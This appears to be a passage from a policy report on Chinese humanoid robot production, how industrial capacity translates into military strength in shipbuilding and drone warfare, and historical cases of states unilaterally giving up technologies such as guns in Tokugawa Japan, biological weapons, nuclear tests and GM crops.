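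Counts of Chinese humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 range from about 18,500 to over 40,000. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports the highest count, which comes from an industry body called the Committee of 100. The 2023 guidelines called for a body of that name to promote the industry. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three other counts, and TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives one from the market research firm IDC.

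| Who counted | Shipped by Chinese makers, January–June 2026 | Shipped worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Committee of 100 | over 40,000 | about 41,000 (from its 97% Chinese share) |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (Chinese) | over 30,000 | not given |
| IDC | over 19,000 | nearly 25,000 |
| Counterpoint Research | not given | over 22,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | about 18,500 (from its 97% Chinese share) | 19,100 |

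Wei may have meant every humanoid China had ever made. Adding IDC's 19,000 to the 14,400 shipped in 2025 and perhaps 5,000 from earlier years gives about 38,000, close to the official figure. This reading would not explain the Committee of 100's count, which covers only six months. According to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026), from China Economic Net, the committee did not disclose its method. It may have included machines that other counts left out, such as wheeled ones.

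This uncertainty also affects the forecast for the year. If China made 40,000 humanoids in the first half, it needs to make 60,000 in the second to reach 100,000. If it made 19,000, it needs to make 81,000, more than four times its first-half output. Denain and Rivière find that world production has been doubling every six months, which would give about 64,000 humanoids worldwide for 2026. That is close to the 60,000 forecast in TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

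Even by the lowest count, China has achieved mass production. It also has globally influential companies, since AgiBot and Unitree together ship about three-quarters of the world's humanoids. It has not fully secured its supply of core parts, some of which still come from Europe and Japan.

### Who buys them, and what the robots do

Denain and Rivière think most humanoids are bought for research or marketing, because today's machines can't do much useful work. That may be changing. According to a count reported by TechNode, industrial and commercial uses accounted for more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026, up from about 50% a year earlier.

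But industrial customers do not always use humanoids for industrial work. UBTech sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, and its orders came from centres that collect training data as well as from car factories and warehouses. At these centres, a humanoid may fold the same towel all day to produce data for training later robots. The state supports many of the centres, so some of the demand for humanoids comes from state-backed work to make them useful.

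The best documented speed comes from parcel sorting. The start-up Robotera has placed robots in more than ten logistics centres with China Post and the courier SF Express, and some have reached 85% of human efficiency, according to an AI-generated digest that Caixin published with its article. The digest gives only this top figure, without an average or an error rate. It is still well above the 50% that UBTech's founder gave for humanoids in factories. Parcels suit robots because most don't need a precise grip, whereas MERICS reports that Chinese humanoids struggle to assemble cables or insert small parts.

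Factory trials have begun too. In December 2025 a humanoid from Spirit AI started final testing of battery packs at a CATL battery plant, a job much like the one in the official form. In April 2026 AgiBot livestreamed its robots doing assembly-line tasks at a tablet factory. A livestream is better evidence than an edited video, but it can't show how often the robots need help over a month.

Price is another obstacle. MERICS cites a Chinese brokerage's estimate that a humanoid becomes worth buying at 160,000 yuan, or two years' pay for a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year. The average price is 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. The estimate assumes that the robot does a whole worker's job. At 85% of a worker's pace, the break-even price falls to 136,000 yuan, and at half the pace it falls to 80,000. A second shift would double those figures. Unitree's G1 sells for about €11,650, or just under 100,000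 yuan, but that price helps a factory only if the robot can do the work.

If China made 100,000 humanoids in 2026 and put them all to work at half a person's pace, they would do the work of 50,000 people in a country with about 122 million factory workers. A rival that built none that year would therefore give up almost no output. However, it would lose practice in making humanoids and the data they collect, which could matter a great deal if the robots became capable.

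### How fast production could rise

Denain and Rivière try to work out what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs at the end of 2027. The first constraint would be building new factories. China can build one in six to nine months if cost doesn't matter, while Western countries usually need two years or more. Western companies could save time by converting car plants. Ford took eight to ten months to refit one in Kentucky for electric cars.

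Denain and Rivière conclude that the world could be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million if the supply of joint gears grew fast enough. TechNode reports an IDC forecast of just over 750,000 for 2030. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories throughout, so they leave out the robots building robots that Binder expects to drive growth.

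On these figures, a Western country that had stopped making humanoids but kept its car industry might start again within a year. Restarting would take longer if it had also lost its engineers and parts suppliers.

### The draft standards

MIIT's committee on humanoid standards released a first framework at the end of February 2026, covering areas from robot brains and limbs to safety and ethics. In August the ministry published a draft guide that proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies applying them. *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), a Xinhua report, describes plans for common terms and interfaces, and for methods of testing and grading robots' abilities. The ministry also wants standards for ethics and for assessing effects on society, which goes further than the 2023 guidelines.

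The draft defines humanoids as AI-driven machines with human-like forms and abilities that can carry out complex tasks autonomously. Many robots on sale today might not qualify, since they follow a script or are controlled by a remote operator. Applying the definition strictly would considerably reduce China's production figures.

The ministry also proposes a unique identifier for each robot. A platform launched in Beijing in June 2026 can already give a humanoid an identity that lasts from its design to its recycling, according to the Beijing government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). If every maker had to register its robots this way, officials could determine how many China produces. In October the ministry still had not released the final guide. The 2028 deadline is a year later than the ministry's target for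 having humanoids throughout the economy.

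## How far factory capacity turns into military power

A country with more factories can make more weapons and replace more of those it loses. According to Binder, American war planners funded Leontief's input-output tables to learn how quickly industry could switch to making weapons. Binder thinks military power still depends on industrial capacity, and that an automated economy would need no workers in its weapons plants. If he is right, a country that limited its factory robots would also weaken its army, even if robots were never used in combat.

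### From car plants to weapons

If a government ordered an electric-car plant to make military vehicles, engineers would have to replace the frames that hold parts in place, reprogram the robots and retrain the staff. The plant's existing machine tools can cut many of the new vehicle's parts. Industrial robots make the switch easier because a reprogrammable arm can weld something else, while a machine built for a single job may be useless. Suppliers matter as much as the plant. Grant-Chapman and colleagues credit nearby makers of motors, sensors and batteries for much of China's success in robotics. Those companies could also supply drone factories.

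China plans for some conversions of civilian equipment to military use. *Ship Wars* (Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs, 2025), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a 2015 standard that requires new civilian ships to meet military specifications.

Factory capacity counts for little in a short war, because factories take months to convert to military production and an army must start with the weapons it has stored, but its effect becomes large over a long war. Suppose two navies have 300 ships each and each loses ten a month. One repairs or builds eight a month, while the other manages only two. After three months they are still nearly level, with 294 ships and 276, but after two years they have 252 and 108. The real gap would probably grow faster, because the larger navy could sink more ships.

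### Where conversion fails

A car plant can switch to machining steel shell bodies, but it can't fill them. Explosives and propellant come from chemical plants, which need special equipment and must be a safe distance from houses.

A shortage of one material can also hold back a whole assembly line. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) reports on leaked documents from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, about a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan. Each year, the plant could provide bodies for 28,000 more Shahed-type drones, which fly long distances and explode on their targets. That would raise drone output by 78% by 2029. If the fibre ran out, adding robots to the assembly line would not help.

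China is the world's largest shipbuilder, but engines have been a weak point. *Charting a New Course* (Funaiole, 2026), testimony to the US Congress, cites records of 210 French- and German-designed diesel engines, built in China under licence, for 105 Chinese frigates and destroyers.

Armies also have to certify weapons, because a faulty fuse can kill the crew. A new parts supplier may wait a long time for approval, and its staff may need security clearance to see the drawings. China lets secret and open work mix more than one might expect. The state-owned China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC) builds warships beside merchant ships, and over 75% of the merchant tonnage from its yards goes to foreign buyers.

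### How fast output has risen in wartime

Denain and Rivière collected cases in which war suddenly raised demand for a complicated product. The table gives the growth rates for each case, and the last column is calculated as if the faster rate lasted three years.

| | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Rise over three years at the faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 22 times |
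| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 89 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 7 times |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 times | 101 times |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1 | 1.7 times | 5 times |
| Small attack drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 2.3 times |

American fighter output went from doubling about every three years to doubling every eight months. The United States did this partly by converting car factories, and output fell sharply once the war no longer required it. Synthetic rubber had the fastest growth in the table, but it started from almost nothing, so the industry took four years to build even with huge government spending. A country that has let an industry disappear would probably face a delay more like the one for rubber.

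The drone figure looks far too low. Ukraine planned to make about a million drones in 2024 and may make eight or nine million small attack drones in 2026. If it met the 2024 plan and reaches that total, its output will have nearly tripled each year.

When a country has no plant to convert, it has to build one. China can do that in six to nine months at best, while most Western countries need two years or more. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after construction began, though ten to twelve months is more usual in China. If both sides started on the same day, China's new plants could open 15 months earlier. Refitting car plants would remove most of that advantage until suitable plants ran out.

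A large humanoid industry would add greatly to this reserve of plants. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. In a war, some of those plants could make drones or vehicles. A country that had banned humanoids would not have these plants, though it would still have its car industry.

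### The 232-to-1 figure for shipbuilding

The often-repeated claim that China has more than 200 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States comes from a slide by the US Office of Naval Intelligence. Trevithick (2023) published the slide in *Alarming Navy Intel Slide Warns Of China's 200 Times Greater Shipbuilding Capacity* after the Navy confirmed that it was genuine. The slide puts China's capacity at about 23.25 million gross tons and US capacity at less than 100,000, a ratio of at least 232. Later publications, such as CSIS's *Unpacking China's Naval Buildup*, repeat the ratio as 230. The Navy told Trevithick that its analysts had compiled the slide from public sources and did not intend it as a thorough study of China's commercial shipbuilding.

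Gross tonnage measures the volume inside a ship. A container ship is largely empty space for cargo, while a destroyer is packed with radar, weapons and wiring. Shipbuilders therefore often use compensated gross tonnage, which adjusts for how hard a ship is to build. By this measure, a chemical tanker can count four times as much as a container ship, according to StrategyPage's *Sea Transportation*.

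The ratio is also so large because the United States builds almost no merchant ships. Funaiole puts US commercial output in 2025 at effectively zero, which would make the ratio infinite even though American yards were still building warships. Another figure on the slide, that over 70% of China's shipbuilding revenue comes from naval work, looks wrong. Funaiole and colleagues cite data showing that CSSC, which builds most of the navy's ships, earned only 23% of its revenue from defence in 2023.

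Warship comparisons give much smaller ratios. The submarine figures below come from a count by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, as reported in Lendon's *China is building submarines faster than ever, think tank says*. The fleet sizes come from the Navy's slide.

| | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipbuilding capacity, gross tons | 23.25 million | under 100,000 | over 232 |
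| Nuclear submarines launched, 2021–25 | 10 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Their total tonnage | 79,000 | 55,500 | 1.4 |
| Main naval ships, 2020 | 355 | 296 | 1.2 |
| Main naval ships, 2035 (projected) | 475 | 305–317 | about 1.5 |

Nuclear submarines are a hard test for China because experience building merchant ships is of little help in building them. The trend favours China, although it launched only three between 2016 and 2020, when the United States launched seven, as Army Recognition reports. Launch counts don't measure quality or include the boats already at sea. The American nuclear submarine fleet is still much larger, and IISS notes that Chinese designs still differ in quality from American and European ones.

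Commercial tonnage does reflect some things a navy needs, such as docks, steel, cranes and trained welders. Workers had to clear a foreign customer's container ship from a dry dock before they could build the Chinese aircraft carrier *Fujian* there, according to CSIS's *The Threat of China's Shipbuilding Empire*. More than 50 Chinese dry docks could hold a carrier, according to the Navy's slide. Merchant orders keep these yards busy in peacetime, and naval orders help them through slumps in trade.

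The amount of naval work that could replace the merchant work is harder to estimate. Funaiole and colleagues cite an estimate that one carrier gives a yard as much work as ten supertankers, but suspect the real difference is larger. A carrier costs $6–8 billion and a new supertanker about $130–140 million, so one carrier costs about as much as 43 to 62 supertankers. Funaiole also warns that building such different ships together may make a yard less efficient.

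In a war, China's spare docks might matter most for repairs. American destroyers and submarines now take eight to nine years to build, according to Defence Industry Europe, so most wars would end before the United States could replace one sunk at the start. The United States struggles with repairs even in peacetime. In November 2022, 18 of its 50 attack submarines were in maintenance or waiting for it. China could repair more ships at once and use its merchant fleet to carry troops and fuel.

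Funaiole attributes China's lead in shipbuilding to more than 20 years of subsidies, discounted steel and cheap state loans. A country can evidently fall this far behind without limiting robots.

### Drones in Ukraine

The main small attack drone in Ukraine is the FPV (first-person view) drone, which a pilot steers into its target while watching through its camera. Drones of all kinds now account for 95% of battlefield strikes, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister quoted by Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. The output figures below come from several reports:

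- РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* covers FPV drones on both sides.
- Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, gives the Ukrainian president's total.
- Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) covers long-range drones.
- Билык (2026), in *20 миллионов дронов*, reports a warning by the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius.

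| | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, FPV drones in 2026 | 8–9 million | A soldier and former member of parliament's estimate |
| Ukraine, all drones | 10 million a year, with a target of 20 million | President Zelensky, July 2026 |
| Ukraine, long-range drones | about 300 a day, with a target of 1,000 | August 2026 report |
| Russia, FPV drones in 2026 | 7.3 million | Russian plan, according to Ukrainian intelligence |
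| Russia, all drones in 2027 | 20 million | Russian plan, according to Kubilius |

Almost all these numbers come from the warring parties or their supporters. Ukrainian officials want to impress donors with their own output and alarm them about Russia's. Even so, output is clearly rising. Ukraine's General Staff says Russia plans to make three million more FPV drones in 2026 than it did in 2025. Russia's deputy defence minister, quoted in Sputnik's *Supply of Drones to Russian Army More Than Doubled Compared to 2025* (2026), also describes very fast growth.

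Headlines can exaggerate growth in drone production. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that deliveries to the ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025. That is a rise of about 270%, and it covers only deliveries to one agency, not all of Ukraine's production.

Mass production of drones changed how the two armies fight. Yehor Firsov, the soldier who estimated Ukraine's output, said Russian troops once attacked in groups of 30 to 50 and now attack in groups of two to four, because drones can catch almost anyone in the open. But both sides multiplied their output, and neither gained a decisive advantage from it.

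Ukraine has roughly kept pace with Russia in FPV drones, although Russia's economy is about ten times as large. It had help, including €1.2 billion that the EU paid out for drones and missiles on 7 October 2026. FPV drones are also cheap and simple enough for small workshops to assemble, and Denain and Rivière note that production began in such workshops rather than in traditional factories. A limit on industrial robots would have done little to stop it. Ukraine's experience is therefore somewhat reassuring for a country that fears falling behind in robotics, at least while cheap weapons made by people remain so important in combat.

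China might be a much harder rival to match in drones than Russia, because both armies in Ukraine rely on Chinese parts.

### Robots in arms factories

Militaries want automated production partly because workers are scarce. In 2023, US Navy Secretary Carlos Del Toro told Congress that low unemployment made it hard to staff shipyards. Robots can also take over dangerous jobs, such as handling explosives.

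Around 2018, a scientist at the Shenyang Institute of Automation who worked on automating Chinese ammunition plants told the *South China Morning Post* that robots would help triple China's output of bombs and shells within about a decade. His claim has been widely repeated, but it was a forecast about his own project, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to learn how many people still work in those plants. The forecast suggests that China wants automated arms production, but it is poor evidence of how much China has.

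In January 2025 the American weapons company Anduril announced Arsenal-1, a plant of five million square feet near Columbus, Ohio, to make tens of thousands of drones and other autonomous weapons a year. Anduril also promised about 4,000 jobs, so the factory will still depend heavily on human workers. Hadrian, another American company, automates more of the work. Its plants machine parts for rockets, missiles and ships, and its software does much of the planning that skilled machinists used to do, so the company can hire people with no experience and train them quickly.

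A cap on all industrial robots could badly hurt plants like these unless the government exempted arms makers, but a ban on humanoids would barely affect them.

### What output cannot buy

Nuclear weapons limit what a larger conventional arsenal can achieve. In July 2026 China fired a missile from a submarine to a point in the Pacific more than 7,200 kilometres away, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026). The Pentagon thinks China's deployed submarines already carry a longer-range type. A state that can still fire such missiles after being attacked can destroy its enemy's cities however many drones the enemy makes. But nuclear weapons do not prevent every long war. Ukraine, which has none, has fought nuclear-armed Russia for years with shells and drones.

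Software can make a smaller arsenal more effective. A hundred drones that can find their targets without a radio link are more useful than a thousand that jamming brings down. An army can also send a software update to all its drones almost at once, while a new factory takes months to build. This advantage may not last, since the enemy can capture drones and adapt its jamming.

Allies make a bigger difference to the shipbuilding comparison. China builds about 53% of the world's commercial tonnage, and South Korea and Japan, both American allies, together build 38%, so China's advantage over them is only about 1.4 to one. Their yards would be a large reserve for the United States if both governments agreed to help in a war. But the two countries' combined share has fallen from 58% a decade ago, and China holds over 60% of orders for new ships.

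A speaker at a Brookings (2024) discussion judged China's navy nowhere near able to fight at scale in distant seas. A war over Taiwan, however, would be fought close to China's ports and repair yards, while damaged American ships would have to cross the Pacific or use Japanese and South Korean yards within range of Chinese missiles. China's industrial lead would probably matter most in that war, if the fighting lasted long enough for each side to build replacements and repair damage.

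## What happened to states that gave up a technology alone

No state has given up factory robots, so evidence about what a state would lose by doing so has to come from other technologies. States have restricted guns, germ weapons, nuclear tests, nuclear warheads and genetically modified crops. They lost little when the technology added little to their strength, or when their rivals were far away. Ukraine gave up nuclear warheads that might have deterred a hostile neighbour, and it may have suffered terribly as a result.

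Some of these states did not act entirely alone. Ukraine negotiated terms, and the nuclear powers jointly stopped testing. But nobody could force the other side to keep its word, so each state took a risk much like the one a country would take by slowing robotics first.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth, argued that Japan abandoned firearms for more than two centuries and went back to the sword. *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979) summarises his account. Portuguese sailors brought the guns in 1543, during a long civil war, and Japanese smiths copied them so quickly that by 1575 one army had 10,000 gunners. But the samurai, hereditary warriors who had spent their careers mastering the sword, hated facing peasants who had quickly learned to shoot. From 1603, the government of the Tokugawa shoguns (military rulers) made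 gunmaking a monopoly and allowed very little of it.

Perrin took this as proof that people can control technology. The historian Watt doubted that an episode in a closed feudal country during a long peace could prove that much.

Historians of Japan have a more basic objection, that the Japanese kept their guns. One of them, Peter Lorge, called Perrin's view "simply wrong" (quoted by the blogger lupusyonderboy in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*). Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, sets out evidence Japanese scholars have found in local records. In 1687 villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. In one group of mountain villages, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. The villagers used them to hunt and to protect their crops from boar and deer. After crushing a large peasant uprising in 1638, a lord confiscated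 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back the next year.

According to Enomoto, the government mainly wanted to control who could carry swords in public and to stop villages from fighting each other. Lords and peasants also had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other. Japan therefore restricted the use of guns much more than their ownership.

Japan did fall behind in making guns. Lupusyonderboy calculates that at the rate Japan produced them for most of the 18th century, 32 years of output would not have armed the 10,000 gunners of 1575. When Dutch traders offered the shogun flintlock pistols, which were more advanced than Japan's matchlocks, he showed no interest.

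This did Japan almost no harm while it had peace at home and no enemy near its shores. Then an American fleet arrived in 1853 to demand that Japan open its ports. Lecture slides by Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, show how much weapons had improved. In a shooting test at 400 yards, the new Minié rifles hit a large target with 52.5% of shots, and smoothbore muskets with 4.5%. In 1865 the lord of Satsuma, a domain in the south, watched matchlock experts shoot at a metal plate 200 yards away. They mostly missed, and their few hits barely marked it. An 11-year-old boy with an American breech-loading rifle then sent every bullet halfway through the metal.

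Japan caught up partly by copying foreign guns and partly by buying them. Gunnery teachers had made 8,000 muskets for the shogunate by 1861, but the design was Dutch, from 1845, and rifles were already replacing muskets. Satsuma bought about 6,600 foreign guns through Nagasaki in 1867 and 1868. Japanese workshops still could not make breech-loaders, so buyers depended on foreign dealers for them. Satsuma and its allies then used their rifle troops to overthrow the shogunate.

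Japan stayed independent, but the government that had let its weapons stagnate lost power within 15 years of the fleet's arrival. The episode supports Davidson's point that followers can copy a leader, as long as somebody will sell to them. It is poor evidence that a country can safely hold back when it has an armed rival, because Tokugawa Japan had none.

### American biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He said the country would limit its research to defences, such as vaccines. By 1973 the United States had destroyed its stocks of anthrax and other agents.

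Nixon gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, and a change of wind can carry them back to the side that released them. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also had a selfish reason to discourage germ warfare, since a cheap way to kill large numbers of people would help poor countries more than rich ones.

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons but had no inspectors. Soviet leaders soon began to greatly expand their secret programme, much of it hidden inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

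Ken Alibek, a senior scientist at the Soviet weapons agency Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed that the Americans had hidden their programme too. Other countries might also doubt a country that said it had stopped making humanoids, especially if it still had the factories to make them.

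Even so, two decades of Soviet cheating did the United States little visible harm. The Soviet Union never used the weapons against it and gained no obvious political advantage from a programme it had to keep secret. In a major war, the result could have been very different. The United States had accepted a small chance of a catastrophe without knowing how large the Soviet programme was.

### The nuclear test moratorium

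At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its nuclear tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes the pressure this put on Washington, where President Eisenhower wanted to improve America's image but the Pentagon wanted to keep testing. In August, Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. All three ran some final tests in September and October, then stopped.

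The pause in nuclear testing lasted nearly three years, with no treaty and no agreement on inspections. France, which had not joined, carried out its first test in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin.

The White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962) is the text of a broadcast in which President Kennedy described the damage. The Soviet Union had secretly prepared for many months and then carried out more than 40 tests in two months, more than half of them to develop new weapons. Fourteen of the tests were about a megaton or more, which raised the Soviet total in that range from 16 to 30. The United States had carried out 20 of that size before the pause.

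Kennedy was explaining his decision to resume atmospheric tests, so he had good reason to stress the loss. Yet he conceded that the new Soviet tests had not by themselves given the Soviet Union superiority. He worried more about what Soviet scientists would learn from the data over the next two or three years, and about what another series might add if the West made no progress.

The United States needed about two weeks to resume nuclear testing underground, but almost eight months to prepare its tests in the atmosphere. The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The moratorium had slowed the arms race for three years, but both countries then rushed through much of the testing they had put off.

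Kennedy said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. Some people had suggested trying one while keeping the laboratories ready to test, but he thought that was impossible because good scientists would not stay focused on an experiment that might never happen. Less than a year later, in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, Kennedy (1963) postponed some tests during treaty talks and said the country was keeping its "capability and readiness to resume". Laboratories can apparently stay ready more easily for a few months than for years.

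A country that limited humanoids only while its rivals did would have the same difficulty, because its best robot engineers might leave for other work. Paying them to do safety research would keep some of them in the field.

Pressure to resume nuclear testing varied between countries. Moore finds in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* that Britain was very reluctant to start again, and that neither its military nor its atomic scientists lobbied hard for tests.

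Nuclear tests also spread fallout across borders, which resembles the danger some people see in robots. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 American government study that tentatively linked fallout from the tests of the 1950s to more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. A country that stopped testing was still exposed to its rivals' fallout. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, the tests that did the most harm to everyone. They kept the military benefit of testing by continuing underground.

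Governments might find it easier to agree on a similar bargain for robots than on a general ban, if they could separate the dangerous machines from the useful ones as clearly. That would be difficult, because a humanoid that can repair a data centre for people can also repair one for an AI system.

### Short-range nuclear weapons in 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, from its ships. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts on 5 October, and neither country waited for a treaty.

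The weapons had lost most of their purpose. A nuclear shell flies a few dozen kilometres, so one fired from the old border between East and West Germany would now have landed in a united, friendly Germany. Soviet troops were leaving eastern Europe, and the Soviet Union was breaking up.

Bush's announcement made it easier for Gorbachev to do something that was already in the Soviet interest. Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* reports that a small team of defence and foreign ministry officials prepared the Soviet response. Their main concerns included losing control of tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus, where nationalist movements were growing. US officials shared this fear.

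The cuts removed thousands of weapons from service within a few years, far faster than negotiated cuts usually do. Each side also hedged. American officials insisted on storing a large share of the warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles, and according to Sokov and Potter the government did not decide to retire them until 2010. Nobody inspected Russia's cuts. Outside analysts estimate that Russia now has well over 1,000 tactical warheads, compared with about 200 for the United States.

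For most of the time since 1991, this gap has done the United States little harm, because it has had stronger conventional forces and plenty of other nuclear weapons. Its allies near Russia have more reason to worry. If China came to fear its own robots, an American limit might produce a response as fast as the one in 1991. Otherwise, the 1991 example gives little reason to expect one.

### Ukraine's nuclear warheads

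When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, which arm long-range missiles and bombers, were on Ukrainian soil. Only Russia and the United States had more. Ukraine also had thousands of tactical warheads. It transferred all the tactical warheads to Russia by May 1992 and the last strategic ones in 1996.

Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons partly because its economy was collapsing and the United States and Russia both pressed it hard. Many Ukrainians had also turned against everything nuclear after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. In return, Ukraine received fuel for its nuclear power stations, relief from some debts and American money for dismantling missiles. In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain also promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it, but the memorandum did not oblige anyone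 to defend Ukraine.

Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Whether the nuclear warheads Ukraine gave up could have prevented this depends partly on whether Ukraine could have used them.

Sceptics point out that Moscow controlled the launch codes. The Soviet Union had used the missiles to threaten the United States, and their intercontinental range made them a poor fit for a war with a neighbour. Warheads also need regular maintenance, and Ukraine had no plant that could make new ones. It would have had to build much of a nuclear weapons industry during an economic collapse and under sanctions, with Russia perhaps ready to attack before Ukraine finished.

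But Ukraine possessed the warheads and had some of the best missile engineers in the world. A factory in Dnipro had built many of the Soviet Union's long-range missiles, and a firm in Kharkiv had designed guidance systems. Within a year or two, these engineers might have bypassed the codes or used the nuclear material in new weapons. Mariana Budjeryn, in *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022), treats what Ukraine gave up as the makings of a deterrent rather than a working one.

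The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1993 that Ukraine needed to keep its nuclear weapons to deter Russia. Steven Miller replied in the same issue that keeping them would make war more likely.

How much Ukraine lost by giving up the weapons depends on how likely it was to gain control of them, and how likely they then were to prevent the invasion. If both chances were even, Ukraine gave up a one-in-four chance of avoiding the war. But keeping the warheads could have isolated a new and very poor state, or led to an earlier Russian attack. Someone who thinks the engineers would have needed ten years, or that Russia would have struck first, would put the chance much lower.

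As with the warheads, a country could have factories and robots on its soil but be unable to use them freely if the software or wireless controls belonged to someone abroad. It would then lose less by giving up the robots than their number suggests.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Scientists make genetically modified crops by altering a plant's genes, for example so that insects cannot eat it. The European Union (EU) approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004. It has allowed very few to be planted since, and farmers there grow only one commercially, an insect-resistant maize grown mostly in Spain. In 2015 the EU let member countries ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and 17 of them ruled it out across their whole territory.

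Europeans distrusted genetically modified (GM) crops, partly because the mad cow disease scandal of the 1990s had damaged their faith in food regulators. Some feared for their health or for wild plants, and others disliked the power of large seed companies. Meanwhile, American, Brazilian and Argentine farmers planted GM soya and maize on a vast scale. The United States, Canada and Argentina brought a trade case against the EU and won most of it in 2006.

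The cost to Europe of restricting GM crops is unusually easy to estimate, because farmers elsewhere grow the same crops with and without the technology. Klümper and Qaim (2014) combined 147 studies from around the world and found that GM crops raised yields by 22% on average. The gains were larger in poor countries, so Europe would probably have gained less. Park and colleagues (2011) estimated that EU farmers would earn €443 million to €929 million more each year if they could plant GM maize, soya, cotton, rapeseed and sugar beet wherever it made sense. EU farms then produced roughly €400 billion of goods a year, so the loss was about 0.1% to 0.2% of output.

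Europe also avoided much of the loss by importing millions of tonnes of soya each year, most of it genetically modified, to feed its animals. European consumers therefore eat meat from animals fed a crop that most European farmers are not allowed to grow.

Estimates of farm income don't include the effect on research. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina because too few Europeans accepted the products. A country that restricted robots might lose its engineers in the same way.

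### The cases compared

The ratings below are rough judgements. The last row adds robots, as they might be if they could do most physical work.

| | Nearby rival | Military value | Everyday economic value | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's guns | None before 1853 | High in war, little in a long peace | Small, for hunting and protecting crops | Moderate, through village registers |
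| US biological weapons | Soviet Union, an ocean away but with missiles | Low for a nuclear power | Almost none | Very hard |
| Nuclear tests | The same | Moderate, through better warheads | Almost none | Easy in the air, harder underground |
| Tactical nuclear weapons | Soviet forces in Europe, already withdrawing | Low by 1991 | None | Hard, since warheads are small |
| Ukraine's warheads | Russia, next door | High if usable | Almost none | Easy, since Russia received them |
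| GM crops in Europe | Trade competitors only | None | Moderate, in one industry | Fairly easy, with genetic tests |
| Capable robots | China, for Japan and Taiwan | Probably high | Very high | Disputed |

The first two columns explain most of the difference in how much these states lost. Biological weapons and nuclear shells added little to an arsenal full of better weapons, so the United States could give them up even though it could not be sure what Moscow was doing. Japan could neglect its guns because the nearest threat was across an ocean. Ukraine had a powerful neighbour with a claim on its territory, and it needed the weapons it had given up when that neighbour invaded.

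Ease of checking matters less when a technology has little value. The Soviet Union hid its germ weapons for two decades without gaining much. Other countries could detect its nuclear tests in 1961, but it still gained an advantage because nobody had stopped its preparations. A country limiting its robots would therefore need to watch for a rival's new factories and stocks of parts, as well as finished machines.

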